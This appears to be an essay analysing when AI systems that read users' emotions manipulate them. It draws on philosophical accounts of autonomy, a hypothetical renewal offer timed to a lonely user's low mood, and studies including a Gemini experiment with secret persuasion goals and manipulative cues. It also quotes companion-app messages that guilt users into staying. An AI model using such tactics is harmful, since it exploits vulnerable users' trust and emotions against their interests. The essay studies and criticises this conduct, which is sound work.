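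Christman's test works less well when an influence has shaped the standards people judge by. Paul Benson describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She has deeply absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance, so she probably would not have resisted the idea even if she had noticed herself absorbing it. Similarly, someone who has confided only in a chatbot for a year may approve of how she came to depend on it, and it is hard to tell how much weight to give that approval.

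In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life. He argues that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. A shop that makes a customer sad in order to sell her a coat interferes with her independence. If a wet Sunday had made her just as sad and she had bought the same coat to cheer herself up, her independence would be intact, because nobody would have manipulated her.

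This explains why people object to being steered even towards things they like. But it does not help to identify manipulation, because it already relies on that concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that independence has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which kinds self-government requires. Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, which would suggest that manipulating someone out of a worthless pursuit does not deprive them of any valuable autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) considers that claim too strong.

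Relational accounts tie autonomy to people's relationships and social conditions. Causal versions hold that relationships can develop or stunt the capacity for autonomy. A chatbot that draws a user away from her friends could then damage her autonomy without distorting any particular decision, because she loses the people who would have helped her think. Constitutive versions hold that outside conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, for example, thinks autonomy requires real power over the important choices in one's life. By that standard, someone with nobody else to talk to may lack autonomy in her relationship with a companion app even if she reasons well.

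If isolated or oppressed people are not autonomous, as constitutive accounts imply, others have an excuse to overrule them. Uma Narayan warns against treating women who live under constraining customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and a company could condescend to its lonely users in the same way. It is safer to treat people's isolation as a reason to take more care in influencing them than as proof that their choices don't count.

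### Farina's argument

Farina argues that AI able to recognise and alter emotions could restrict autonomy. By autonomy Farina means the capacity to act intentionally and to check one's motives against one's beliefs and desires. The argument runs as follows:

1. Properly designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
2. Emotions influence practical deliberation, the reflective evaluation people carry out when deciding how to act.
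3. AI systems can therefore restrict or interfere with practical deliberation.
4. Practical deliberation is what justifies calling people autonomous agents.
5. AI systems can therefore restrict autonomous agency.

Farina claims only that such manipulation is possible for some people in some cases, so the small effects that researchers have measured do not refute the first premise. But Farina adopts Klenk's idea that manipulation involves an injustice, so the premise already implies that someone is wronged. A critic who doubts that a recommender wrongs anyone could accept that it alters emotions and still reject the premise.

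Farina supports the second premise with two theories. According to the stronger one, a moral judgement is an emotion, and reasoning only justifies it afterwards. Anyone who controlled people's emotions would therefore control their moral judgements. However, this theory undermines the fourth premise. If deliberation never guides moral choice, AI cannot take that guidance away, and deliberation is a poor basis for calling anyone autonomous. According to the weaker theory, which Farina takes from Christine Tappolet, emotions are perceptions of what we value and help us act accordingly. This fits the argument better, but it means an induced emotion can improve deliberation by drawing attention to something that matters.

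The third step is the weakest. The first two premises imply that AI can influence deliberation, but influencing deliberation is not the same as restricting it. A friend who tells you that your mother is ill changes your emotions and your plans, but leaves you better able to decide whether to go home. To establish that an influence restricts deliberation, Farina would have to show that it makes people worse at evaluating their motives. Farina suggests this could happen if people become convinced that they need not reflect at all, or if they reflect only to justify a choice they have already made.

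Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a low mood raises the share of people who accept a late-night offer from 2% to 3%. Of 100 people, 97 would refuse in either mood, two would accept in either mood, and one would change her answer. The low mood changed her choice, but we cannot tell from these figures alone whether it made her deliberate less well. She may have thought about the offer as carefully as she usually does.

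Farina responds to a similar objection, that people keep some autonomy as long as nobody forces them to act, by citing experiments in which people's surroundings strongly affected what they did. But surroundings have this effect whether or not anyone designed them to. If the effect alone restricted autonomy, AI would be just one of thousands of things that restrict it.

The fourth premise is also open to doubt. The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that acting on a whim can express what people care about better than acting on motives they have examined. And Farina accepts in a footnote that people can act autonomously on false beliefs. If Othello's false belief about Desdemona leaves his autonomy intact, Farina needs to explain why his jealousy would destroy it.

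A narrower argument avoids most of these problems. By inducing or exploiting an emotion, AI can sometimes lead people to make a choice they would disown if they understood how they came to make it. On Christman's account, that choice is less their own, even if they can still generally deliberate as well as before. This conclusion is more modest than Farina's, and whether it applies to a given product depends on how users react when they find out what the product did.

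### Buss's objection

Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they do not take the choice away. In Martin and Strudler's account of her argument about deception, people act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances, and deception does not prevent them from doing that. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and if it is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason.

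Buss adds that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, in which people charm, tease and conceal their feelings, and few would want a courtship without any of this.

Martin and Strudler answer with a story by Kierkegaard that Buss also discusses. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, then abandons her. She chose to love him and saw her choice as justified, but he was not the man she believed him to be. Martin and Strudler propose that the more deeply people are mistaken about the facts, the less autonomous their choice is, unless they are at fault for the mistake or were taking a reasonable gamble. Columbus sailed for India on the best evidence he had and knew he might be wrong, so his mistake did not make his choice less autonomous. Cordelia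 was also taking a gamble, but Johannes had misled her about what kind of gamble it was.

They also argue that Johannes took over part of Cordelia's decision by winning her trust. Because she accepted what he told her without question, he controlled the information she used to decide. This reply matters for companion chatbots, whose users may come to accept advice as they would from a friend. The reply about factual error is less relevant to emotional targeting, because a widow who buys something from a salesman in the week of the funeral may have every fact right.

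Deceiving people who trust us is not always wrong. Martin and Strudler describe a soldier returning from Iraq who asks a friend to bring her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend invents an errand, and the husband is delighted to find his wife there. Christman's test would explain why this case differs from Cordelia's, since the husband is glad when he learns how the friend got him there.

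Consent also helps to answer the example of love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the forms of manipulation an autonomous person would accept may not be wrong. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, argues that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people sometimes want to be swept off their feet. People who go on a date expect the other person to try to charm them and can try the same in return, whereas someone cancelling a subscription hasn't agreed to any such attempt.

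Buss's account of self-government leaves some room for the view she attacks. She contrasts healthy people with people suffering from an "affliction", such as intense fear, anxiety or depression. Even on her account, then, frightening someone badly enough to distort their reasoning would damage their autonomy. The mild sadness in the spending experiments would not be enough to do so. Her three-step argument also does not cover people who give in to nagging against their better judgement, because they do not see their choice as justified. So autonomy may explain what is wrong with extreme emotional manipulation and some kinds of pressure, but many milder cases need another explanation.

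### Harm, levers and a person's own agency

The simplest alternative is that manipulation is wrong because it harms people. It can keep someone in an abusive relationship or persuade them to accept an exploitative contract. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think harm is the whole explanation, because people also object to manipulation that benefits them. A patient whose nurse flirted with him to get him to take his heart medicine may be angry when he finds out why, even if the medicine saved his life.

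*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes a broader argument based on welfare. People usually know their own situation best, and manipulators replace their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less. This is a strong objection to software that misreads moods. It would weaken if software let a company know people better than they know themselves, but the company could still use that knowledge to increase its sales rather than their welfare.

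*Evaluating Manipulation* also describes Kantian objections to manipulation, which do not depend on who knows best. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", caring about what effect a reason will have rather than whether it justifies anything. On this view, manipulation is wrong because it operates a person like a device. The software that chose the guilt message for departing customers did almost exactly this, since it recorded only which message kept the most people.

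This explanation could condemn every appeal to feeling. If respecting people means addressing them only as unemotional reasoners, comforting a friend would be disrespectful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better view, in which we value people as passionate reasoners whose emotions are part of their judgement. On this view, a doctor can respect a patient by taking her fear seriously and helping her work out what it is about, whereas someone who raises or lowers her fear merely to get a signature uses it as a means of controlling her.

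Massimo Renzo gives a different Kantian explanation. He holds that manipulators turn people's own ability to reason against them, which would mean they use that ability as a means to their own ends. When a customer stays because her AI companion "will be so sad" if she leaves, the company is using her kindness to keep her paying. People often feel humiliated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, perhaps because their own reasoning helped the manipulator.

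Renzo applies this to well-meant manipulation too. If I manipulate you into achieving your own goal, I still impose an end on you, because I don't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The nurse's patient can complain about that and still be glad to be alive. But someone who asks a friend to use any trick that will get her to the gym has already decided how to pursue her goal, so Renzo's complaint doesn't seem to apply to her.

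Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong because manipulators set up unfair terms of social exchange, and that what counts as unfair depends on the relationship. For example, exploiting someone's nerves is fair in poker but not in therapy. A company that presents a chatbot as a friend and uses that friendship to sell things breaks the terms it offered.

### Gibert's rights and mental integrity

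Sophie Gibert rejects the assumption that manipulation is wrong in a distinctive way. According to her summary in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), when manipulating people is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right they have against interference, not because it impairs or circumvents their reasoning.

She supports this with cases in which someone worsens another person's reasoning without seeming to wrong them. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for being cautious until he takes bad shots. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and doesn't owe him an apology.

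Parmer (2024) replies in *Manipulation in Work and Play* that people do disagree about whether such sales and courtroom tactics are acceptable. Even if the tactics are acceptable, the conventions of a competition may suspend a general rule against manipulation. The police owe the hostage taker no apology for manipulating him, but they also owe him none for locking him up, and locking people up is normally wrong. The lack of an apology therefore does not show that manipulation is innocent by default.

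Parmer's stronger objection is that Gibert accepts a right not to be misled but denies a right against manipulation. Parmer finds this arbitrary, at least without a general theory of rights against interference. In one of Gibert's cases, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says Molly wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled.

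Gibert's view is usefully specific about emotional targeting. A company that secretly records someone's voice to estimate her mood may infringe her right to privacy, and one that invents a deadline misleads her. But suppose the company uses only what she knowingly told it, says nothing false, and waits until the night she feels worst to make an offer. Gibert must then either identify another right that the company infringed or conclude that it did not wrong her.

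A right to mental integrity, which the philosopher Thomas Douglas discussed in 2026, might fill this gap. It would protect people from certain kinds of interference with their minds, much as a right to bodily integrity forbids others to touch or alter their bodies without consent. The comparison gives some independent reason to believe in such a right, which matters because critics accuse Gibert of inventing rights to suit her cases.

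The comparison is imperfect, though, because we can go all day without anyone touching us, but every conversation changes our minds in some way. The right therefore cannot forbid all influence without consent. It needs a test for which influences count as interference, and the obvious candidates are the ones philosophers have used to define manipulation, such as bypassing reason or creating faulty emotions. The right would also apply more naturally to a company that makes a customer afraid than to one that waits until she is afraid, because the second company does not affect her mind until it makes the offer.

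### Manipulating someone for her own good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy returns to Irving and Tonya with a case in which Irving means well. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably think he did the right thing but should have used an honest method if one would have worked. If they are right, his act was pro tanto wrong, though justified on balance.

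The explanations of why manipulation is wrong have different implications for this case. If manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, Irving did nothing wrong. If it is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the answer is less clear, because he helped Tonya keep to her own decision. A defender of the autonomy explanation can say he reduced her autonomy for an evening but increased it over her life. On Renzo's view, Irving imposed an end on Tonya even though it was also hers. Renzo's explanation fits the common judgement best, because it explains what Irving should regret even if everything turns out well.

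The case also depends on Tonya having really decided to leave. Marilyn Friedman argues that someone who stays with an abuser can be autonomous if she has reflected and is acting on religious or moral norms she cares deeply about. If Tonya wanted to return on that basis, Irving would be overriding her values to protect her. He might still be justified, but he could no longer claim to be defending her own choice.

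Good intentions do not excuse manipulation when less is at stake. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses attempts to make someone feel better that seem misguided or even wrong, although cheering people up is usually part of friendship. A man who has just lost his job may want to be angry for a while, and a friend who keeps trying to cheer him up until he laughs has decided for him that he should not be.

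Whether a person asked for an influence beforehand matters more than whether it is well meant. Farina accepts that people who struggle to control an emotion may want an app that warns them or steers them away from what they usually do when they feel it. If Tonya had set up an app that responded to any message she drafted to her former partner by reminding her why she left, the app would be carrying out her decision.

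Without such a request, manipulation by an app is harder to excuse than Irving's, because Irving knows Tonya and her partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 users write about going back to a former partner and that 10% of those partners were abusive. Software flags 80% of the users with abusive partners and 10% of the others, which is 800 users correctly and 900 by mistake. If it frightens everyone it flags into staying away, more than half of the people it manipulates did not have an abusive partner. If it openly asks them whether they feel safe, its mistakes do little harm to those 900 people.

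## When using a person's emotional state counts as manipulation

Software that asks a user whether she feels safe has already inferred something about her state of mind, but it does not manipulate her by asking. Doctors, teachers and friends also read people's moods to speak to them well. A doctor who sees that a patient is too shaken to take anything in will explain the treatment again the next day. A teacher who notices that a pupil is close to tears will correct her work in private.

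Knowing how someone feels is not enough for manipulation, because people can also use that knowledge to help. Iago exploits Othello's insecurity, but if Desdemona knew about it, she could use it to reassure him. Manipulation doesn't require this knowledge either, since a company can send the same guilt-inducing message to every departing customer without knowing how any of them feels.

Ignoring a person's emotional state can be a failing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, in which someone tries too hard or in the wrong ways to influence others. At the opposite extreme is someone who withholds useful advice or lets a drunk guest drive home. An assistant that answered a terrified user the same way it answered a cheerful one would be closer to this opposite fault. A charge of manipulation has to concern what software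 does with its estimate of a user's mood, though people may still object to the estimate itself on privacy grounds.

### A renewal offer at one in the morning

Suppose that Nora pays $120 a year for an AI assistant. For two weeks she has written to it after midnight about a coming review at work and about living in a city where she knows nobody. The assistant infers, correctly, that she is anxious and lonely. Her plan runs out in ten days, and she can renew it at the same price on any of them. If she doesn't, a free version will still answer her, but only up to 30 messages a day. The company wants her to renew, and its assistant could do any of five things:

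- Wait: it holds the offer back until Saturday afternoon, when her messages sound calmer.
- Make a late offer: it describes the plan truthfully at one in the morning, because people in her state are more likely to accept.
- Alarm her: it dwells on how frightening the nights before her review will be with nobody to talk to, although the free version would still be there.
- Claim to be hurt: it tells her that it will be hurt if she leaves.
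- Ask: it tells her that she sounds anxious and perhaps lonely, that her plan has ten days left, and that it can raise the renewal another day if she prefers.

The table shows whether each act counts as manipulation under five accounts. These describe manipulation as hidden influence, as influence that works by causing a mistake, as pressure short of coercion, as influence chosen without care for whether it reveals reasons, and as a cluster of features with no strict definition.

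| Act | Hidden influence | Mistake | Pressure | Carelessness | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No: the company has no need to hide the delay | No: she decides with a clear head | No: refusing costs her nothing | No, if it waits so that she can weigh the offer | Has few of the features |
| Make a late offer | Yes: she cannot see why it came at that hour | Only if her mood misleads her about the plan | No: refusing costs her nothing | Yes: the company chose the hour only for its sales | Has several features, so a middling case |
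| Alarm her | Yes, if she takes it for honest concern | Yes: her fear exceeds the danger | Doubtful: it predicts something bad but does not threaten it | Yes: the alarm sells without giving her a good reason | Close to a typical case |
| Claim to be hurt | Partly: the appeal is obvious, but the sales aim may not be | Yes, if she feels guilty towards something that cannot suffer | Yes: she has to bear the guilt to refuse | Yes: the line works whether or not she has reason to stay | Close to a typical case |
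| Ask | No: it tells her what it inferred | No, if it presents the inference as a guess | No: waiting costs her nothing | No: it gives her a fact that bears on her decision | Has few of the features |

The accounts mostly agree about the assistant alarming Nora and claiming to be hurt. The political theorist Keith Dowding gives another reason to object to the claim of hurt. He proposes that in an ideal democracy, persuaders would not appeal to emotions they do not share. If the assistant has no feelings, it appeals to an emotion that nobody has.

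Whether waiting or asking is manipulative depends on the details. Suppose the company waits only because customers who buy when they are upset ask for more refunds. It then doesn't care about Nora's reasons, so the carelessness account seems to imply that it manipulates her by making the offer at a time that suits her. That is hard to believe, and it counts against judging an influence only by why someone chose it. Asking can also go wrong, because if the assistant confidently told Nora that she was lonely when she was only tired, it might give her a false belief about herself.

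### The true offer at the low point

The accounts differ most on the late offer. Everything in it is true, Nora can refuse without penalty, and the assistant did not cause her mood.

The company could compare itself to a street vendor who brings out umbrellas when it starts to rain, since the vendor also chooses the moment when people are most likely to buy and nobody calls that manipulation. But an umbrella is more useful for as long as the rain lasts, whereas Nora is deciding at one in the morning about a whole year.

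Suppose that being able to write more than 30 messages is worth $2 to her on a bad night and nothing on other nights. The plan is worth its price only if she will have more than 60 bad nights in the year. On a calm afternoon she expects 20, which makes the plan worth $40. At one in the morning she cannot imagine feeling better and expects 100, which makes it worth $200. If 20 is about right, her mood has led her into a mistake that costs her $80, and the late offer would count as manipulation under Robert Noggle's Mistake Account. If she will really have 80 bad nights, the plan is worth $160 to her, and buying it at night was a good choice that she would have failed to make in the afternoon. On Noggle's account, the company has then probably not manipulated her. A one-night pass for $2 would avoid most of this difficulty, because she would be paying only for the night she is in that mood.

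The accounts also differ in how many people they cover. Suppose the company makes the late offer to 1,000 users like Nora and 120 renew, whereas 100 would have renewed on a calm afternoon. If those 100 are among the 120, the timing changed 20 decisions. It is hard to argue that the timing led anyone else into a mistake, so under the Mistake Account there are at most 20 cases of manipulation, and fewer if some of the 20 judged the plan's value correctly. Under the hidden-influence and carelessness accounts, one can criticise how the company treated all 1,000, including the 880 who refused. A customer who wants her money back needs to know whether she is one of the 20, but a regulator can decide whether to forbid the practice without knowing which users those were.

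Under the carelessness account, the evidence of manipulation lies in how the company chose the hour. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons to the user. In Nora's case, the two offers might have the same wording and differ only in the hour. Even the hour might be the same if she never opens the app before midnight. An auditor would therefore learn little from the message and would need the company's records of how it set the timing. Klenk similarly notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

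The company might also reply that it did nothing to change Nora's mood. *Empathy, social media, and directed altruistic living organ donation* suggests that letting emotion influence a decision to donate an organ, as it often does between relatives, may differ from deliberately provoking that emotion. The late offer differs from alarming Nora in this way, but the distinction does not fully excuse it, because the company chose the hour when her loneliness would influence her most.

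Another defence is that the company changed only the timing of an offer, not anything in Nora's mind. Claudia Mills preferred to reserve "manipulation" for some ways of changing a person's inner state, rather than the external features of her choice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Iago also changes the outside world when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Iago does this to affect Othello's mind, just as the company times its offer to affect Nora's.

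Whether the late offer involves pressure depends on how broadly we define it. Nora faces no penalty for refusing. However, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992 that influence becomes manipulative when someone stops trying to convince a person in good faith and deliberately puts pressure on what they take to be the manipulable parts of that person's motivation. A company that saves its offers for times when people are lonely comes close to this, even if each offer is polite.

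On Cohen's cluster account, the late offer has some features of manipulation and lacks others. It exploits a vulnerability, is not transparent, serves the company, and comes while Nora is confiding, when she would not expect a sales pitch. But she is free to think it over, and it may not harm her.

The most defensible view is that the company's practice is manipulative if it times an offer for when customers are lonely because loneliness raises sales, and the purchase will last longer than the loneliness. Whether the company manipulated Nora in particular depends on whether her mood misled her, and she and the company may both be unable to tell.

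### Four practical tests

Designers and regulators cannot wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of manipulation. They could ask four questions about a proposed message: whether the influence would fail if it were disclosed, whether the emotion fits the facts, whether the person would make the same choice when calm, and whose interests the message is meant to serve. Each question helps identify some manipulation, but each has counterexamples.

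There is now good evidence that disclosure can reduce manipulative influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them began seeing notices that named the kind of pressure in each manipulative reply. They could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. People without the notices moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, and people with them moved 3.3. These notices were much more specific than the general announcement in the Adelaide experiment, which may be why they worked better.

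The notices could work without making people confront the chatbot. Only 4.6% of the messages from people who saw them challenged its motives, and 40.5% did not push back at all. Part of the effect may have come from general distrust, since people who saw the notices also rated the chatbot as less capable and its advice as less accurate. The researchers could make the notices reliable only because the chatbot recorded its tactics as it planned each reply. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to publish such records.

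The late offer would probably fail the disclosure test, but some manipulation works even when people know about it. Klenk gives the example of a service that is easy to join and tiresome to cancel. Customers can see exactly what the company is doing, but knowing this doesn't make it any easier to cancel.

The test of whether an emotion fits the facts explains what is wrong with alarming Nora without condemning every appeal to emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone is planning something seriously immoral, it may not be manipulative to make them feel guilty about it. But an assistant can still manipulate someone with an emotion that fits the facts. Suppose Nora has not called her sister for two months, her sister is hurt, and the assistant reminds Nora of this just before offering her a family plan. Her guilt is proportionate, but it is a reason to call her sister,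 not to buy the plan. The test works better if it also includes whether the emotion is relevant to the choice being made.

The calm test resembles Robert Goodin's 1980 question of whether an influence is contrary to the presumed will of the person subject to it. It is the easiest of the four tests for a company to turn into a measurement. Suppose a company lets customers cancel with one click for two weeks. Of the 120 users who renewed at their low point, 30 cancel. If they had received the offer on a calm afternoon, 100 would have renewed and 10 of those would have cancelled. Either way, 90 renewals remain, so all the extra sales from the late offer came from people who changed their minds. Real cancellations would understate the problem, since some people who regret a purchase never get round to cancelling.

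However, a person's calm judgment can be wrong. People who are calm tend to underestimate how much they will want something when their feelings are more intense. If Nora really will have 80 bad nights, she would wrongly turn the plan down in the afternoon. It can also be unclear which of a person's choices should count, because they may be calm when making both. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk mention that one of them has installed warnings about screen time but happily dismisses them to keep scrolling.

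The calm test can also miss manipulation. When Irving tricks Tonya into keeping her resolution to stay away from an abusive partner, she does what she would choose in a calmer moment, but he has still manipulated her. A company could similarly frighten a user into renewing a plan that she had already decided to renew.

Asking whose interest set the aim is useful because commercial software often presents the company's aims as the user's. When the assistant claims to be hurt, it makes the company's wish for revenue look like a friend's need. But self-interest alone does not make an act manipulative. The umbrella vendor wants money, and so does the company when its assistant openly asks Nora whether to wait. Good intentions do not rule out manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who, for a student's own benefit, manipulates her into taking a class that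 improves her skills and opens up new careers.

Combining the four answers into a single score would hide why a message failed. The late offer probably fails the disclosure test and serves the company's aim, Nora's loneliness fits the facts, and the calm test gives different results for different customers. These answers suggest that the remedy is to stop using mood to time offers. The alarming message would instead need different wording.

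### What people judge manipulative

Klenk notes that few studies have examined what ordinary people mean by manipulation. The existing studies suggest that people consider several features at once, as the cluster account predicts.

For *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked Americans to imagine a phone app that strongly influenced their eating. In one version, the app flashed subliminal images of healthy food. In another, it sent text messages several times a day with reasons for eating better. The app's maker was either an organisation whose mission matched the person's own interests or one whose mission might not. Among the 428 people in the analysis, those who read about the app that gave reasons found it less manipulative, and so did those who read about the maker whose mission matched their interests. Giving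 reasons had a slightly larger effect than the maker on how manipulative the app seemed, but a smaller effect on how welcome it was.

In a similar scenario, 403 people imagined someone swaying their vote. They found this less manipulative when the person gave reasons, and also when the person was a close friend who shared their outlook rather than an acquaintance. Unlike in the app scenario, how welcome the influence was depended more on whether the person gave reasons than on who the person was. In a follow-up experiment, a shared outlook made more difference than familiarity. This should worry designers of companion chatbots. If a chatbot seems to share its users' outlook because it echoes their views, they may judge its influence less harshly than the same influence from a stranger.

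People can call a chatbot's message manipulative without minding it much. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, showed 1,137 Americans how a fictional companion app replied when a user said goodbye. Each person saw either a neutral reply or one of five others, including "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" People found all five more manipulative than the neutral reply. The needy message, which closely resembles the assistant's claim to be hurt, also made people more inclined to stop using the app (70 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for the neutral reply).

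One message aroused curiosity instead: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People also found it more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it. In a separate experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same message was the most effective of the five at keeping people in the conversation. A company that relied on complaints to find its manipulative messages could therefore miss the most effective one. However, the people who rated the messages were reading about someone else's conversation, and might have reacted differently to a companion they had known for months.

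The setting also affects how people judge a display of feeling. In *The honesty behind tears*, tears made people seem more manipulative on average, and the increase was larger in situations designed to suggest manipulation (from 3.99 to 4.44) than in others (from 3.40 to 3.58). If this carries over to software, an assistant's display of sadness will seem more manipulative next to a subscription renewal button than in ordinary conversation.

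People do not seem to think that manipulation takes away their ability to choose. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* asked 961 people of 46 nationalities to describe an occasion when they suspected that someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing was the most common setting, named by 45%, but people believed they had kept some free choice in every setting. This fits Sarah Buss's view that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets, although people may overestimate how freely they chose. Magda Osman found that people thought conscious control played a larger part than unconscious influence in political settings, and a smaller part in therapy.

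None of these studies asked about an offer timed to someone's mood, so they do not show what most people would think of the late offer to Nora. Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same truthful offer and varying only the hour and the company's reason for choosing it. If people objected only when they learned the reason, that would support accounts in which manipulation depends on how someone chose the influence. If they objected to the hour alone, the user's vulnerability would seem to matter more.

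Such a survey could not settle what manipulation is. Klenk imagines an AI system that convinces its users that hidden influence and induced mistakes are legitimate persuasion. Their approval would come from the system's influence, so it would be no reason to change the definition. The same problem can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings of which replies are manipulative, because raters will treat a tactic as harmless if they fail to notice it or have come to accept it.

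## Measuring manipulative behaviour by chatbots

Researchers who want to compare chatbots, or test one before release, need measures of manipulation that do not depend on philosophers agreeing on a definition. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when the way a chatbot influences someone undermines their ability to reason about a decision, whether or not they change their mind. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds and the person adopts a belief or makes a choice against their interests.

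Propensity, a proxy for process harm, is how often a system uses manipulative tactics. Efficacy, a proxy for outcome harm, is how far the system changes people's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty in a third of its replies has high propensity but no efficacy if all its users ignore these attempts. Efficacy can also be high when propensity is low, as when a chatbot never mentions guilt, fear or deadlines but talks one user in five into a ruinous loan.

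Both measures are imperfect. Counting tactics measures process harm only if the tactics are manipulative, and changing someone's mind is harmful only if the new view is worse. Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments can also change people's minds.

### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered one decision. Some gave their opinion on a public policy, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the rest chose between two food supplements.

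Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then discussed it with a version of Gemini that had a secret goal of pushing them towards one side and was told to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to a version that had the same kind of secret goal but was not told to use the cues, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest read six cards instead, which also favoured one side. Everyone then gave a final view and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. Participants learned at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

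The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- "othering and maligning", which means vilifying or unfairly blaming a group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user
- raising doubts about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used another language model to find the cues, and only in the public policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it only had a secret goal.

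The table gives some of the outcomes, calculated from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side that the cards or chatbot favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | Secret goal only | Secret goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated part of bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
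| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On public policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but made no clear difference to any outcome. Participants rated both versions about 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness. However, the instructions did make people more likely to switch supplements and to put extra money into a fund they already preferred. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds, though the results do not show that the cues are useless.

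Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. Among people who already preferred the fund that the chatbot or cards favoured, 316 of the 644 who talked to the version with cues (49%) moved much further towards that fund, compared with 99 of the 588 who read the cards (17%). The odds ratio divides the number who moved much further by the number who did not in each group, then compares the results, giving (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489), or 4.76. The share who moved much further was slightly less than three times as large in the chatbot group.

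The cards were one-sided too, so comparing the chatbot with them measures what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading. No participant talked to a Gemini that argued openly for its side, so the study cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion by a fluent chatbot. The cards also differed between subjects, and those in the health experiments looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. This may partly explain why the chatbot did so poorly there. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

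Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning a group and raising doubts about the user's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These correlations between conversations don't show that frightening people backfires, because Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

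Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, participants in India were more willing to act on their final view, although fewer had strengthened their initial view.

The study did not test the kind of manipulation that inferred emotional states are supposed to make possible. Gemini had no profile of the participants and no instructions to find out who was lonely or afraid. Akbulut and colleagues leave for future research both personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people and the areas of companionship, romance and mental health. A small effect on paid volunteers choosing between imaginary supplements is weak evidence of how a chatbot might influence someone who has confided in it for months.

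### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps, whose users often say goodbye before they leave. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 12% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A farewell shows exactly when a user is about to leave, so the app can time a message without inferring the user's mood.

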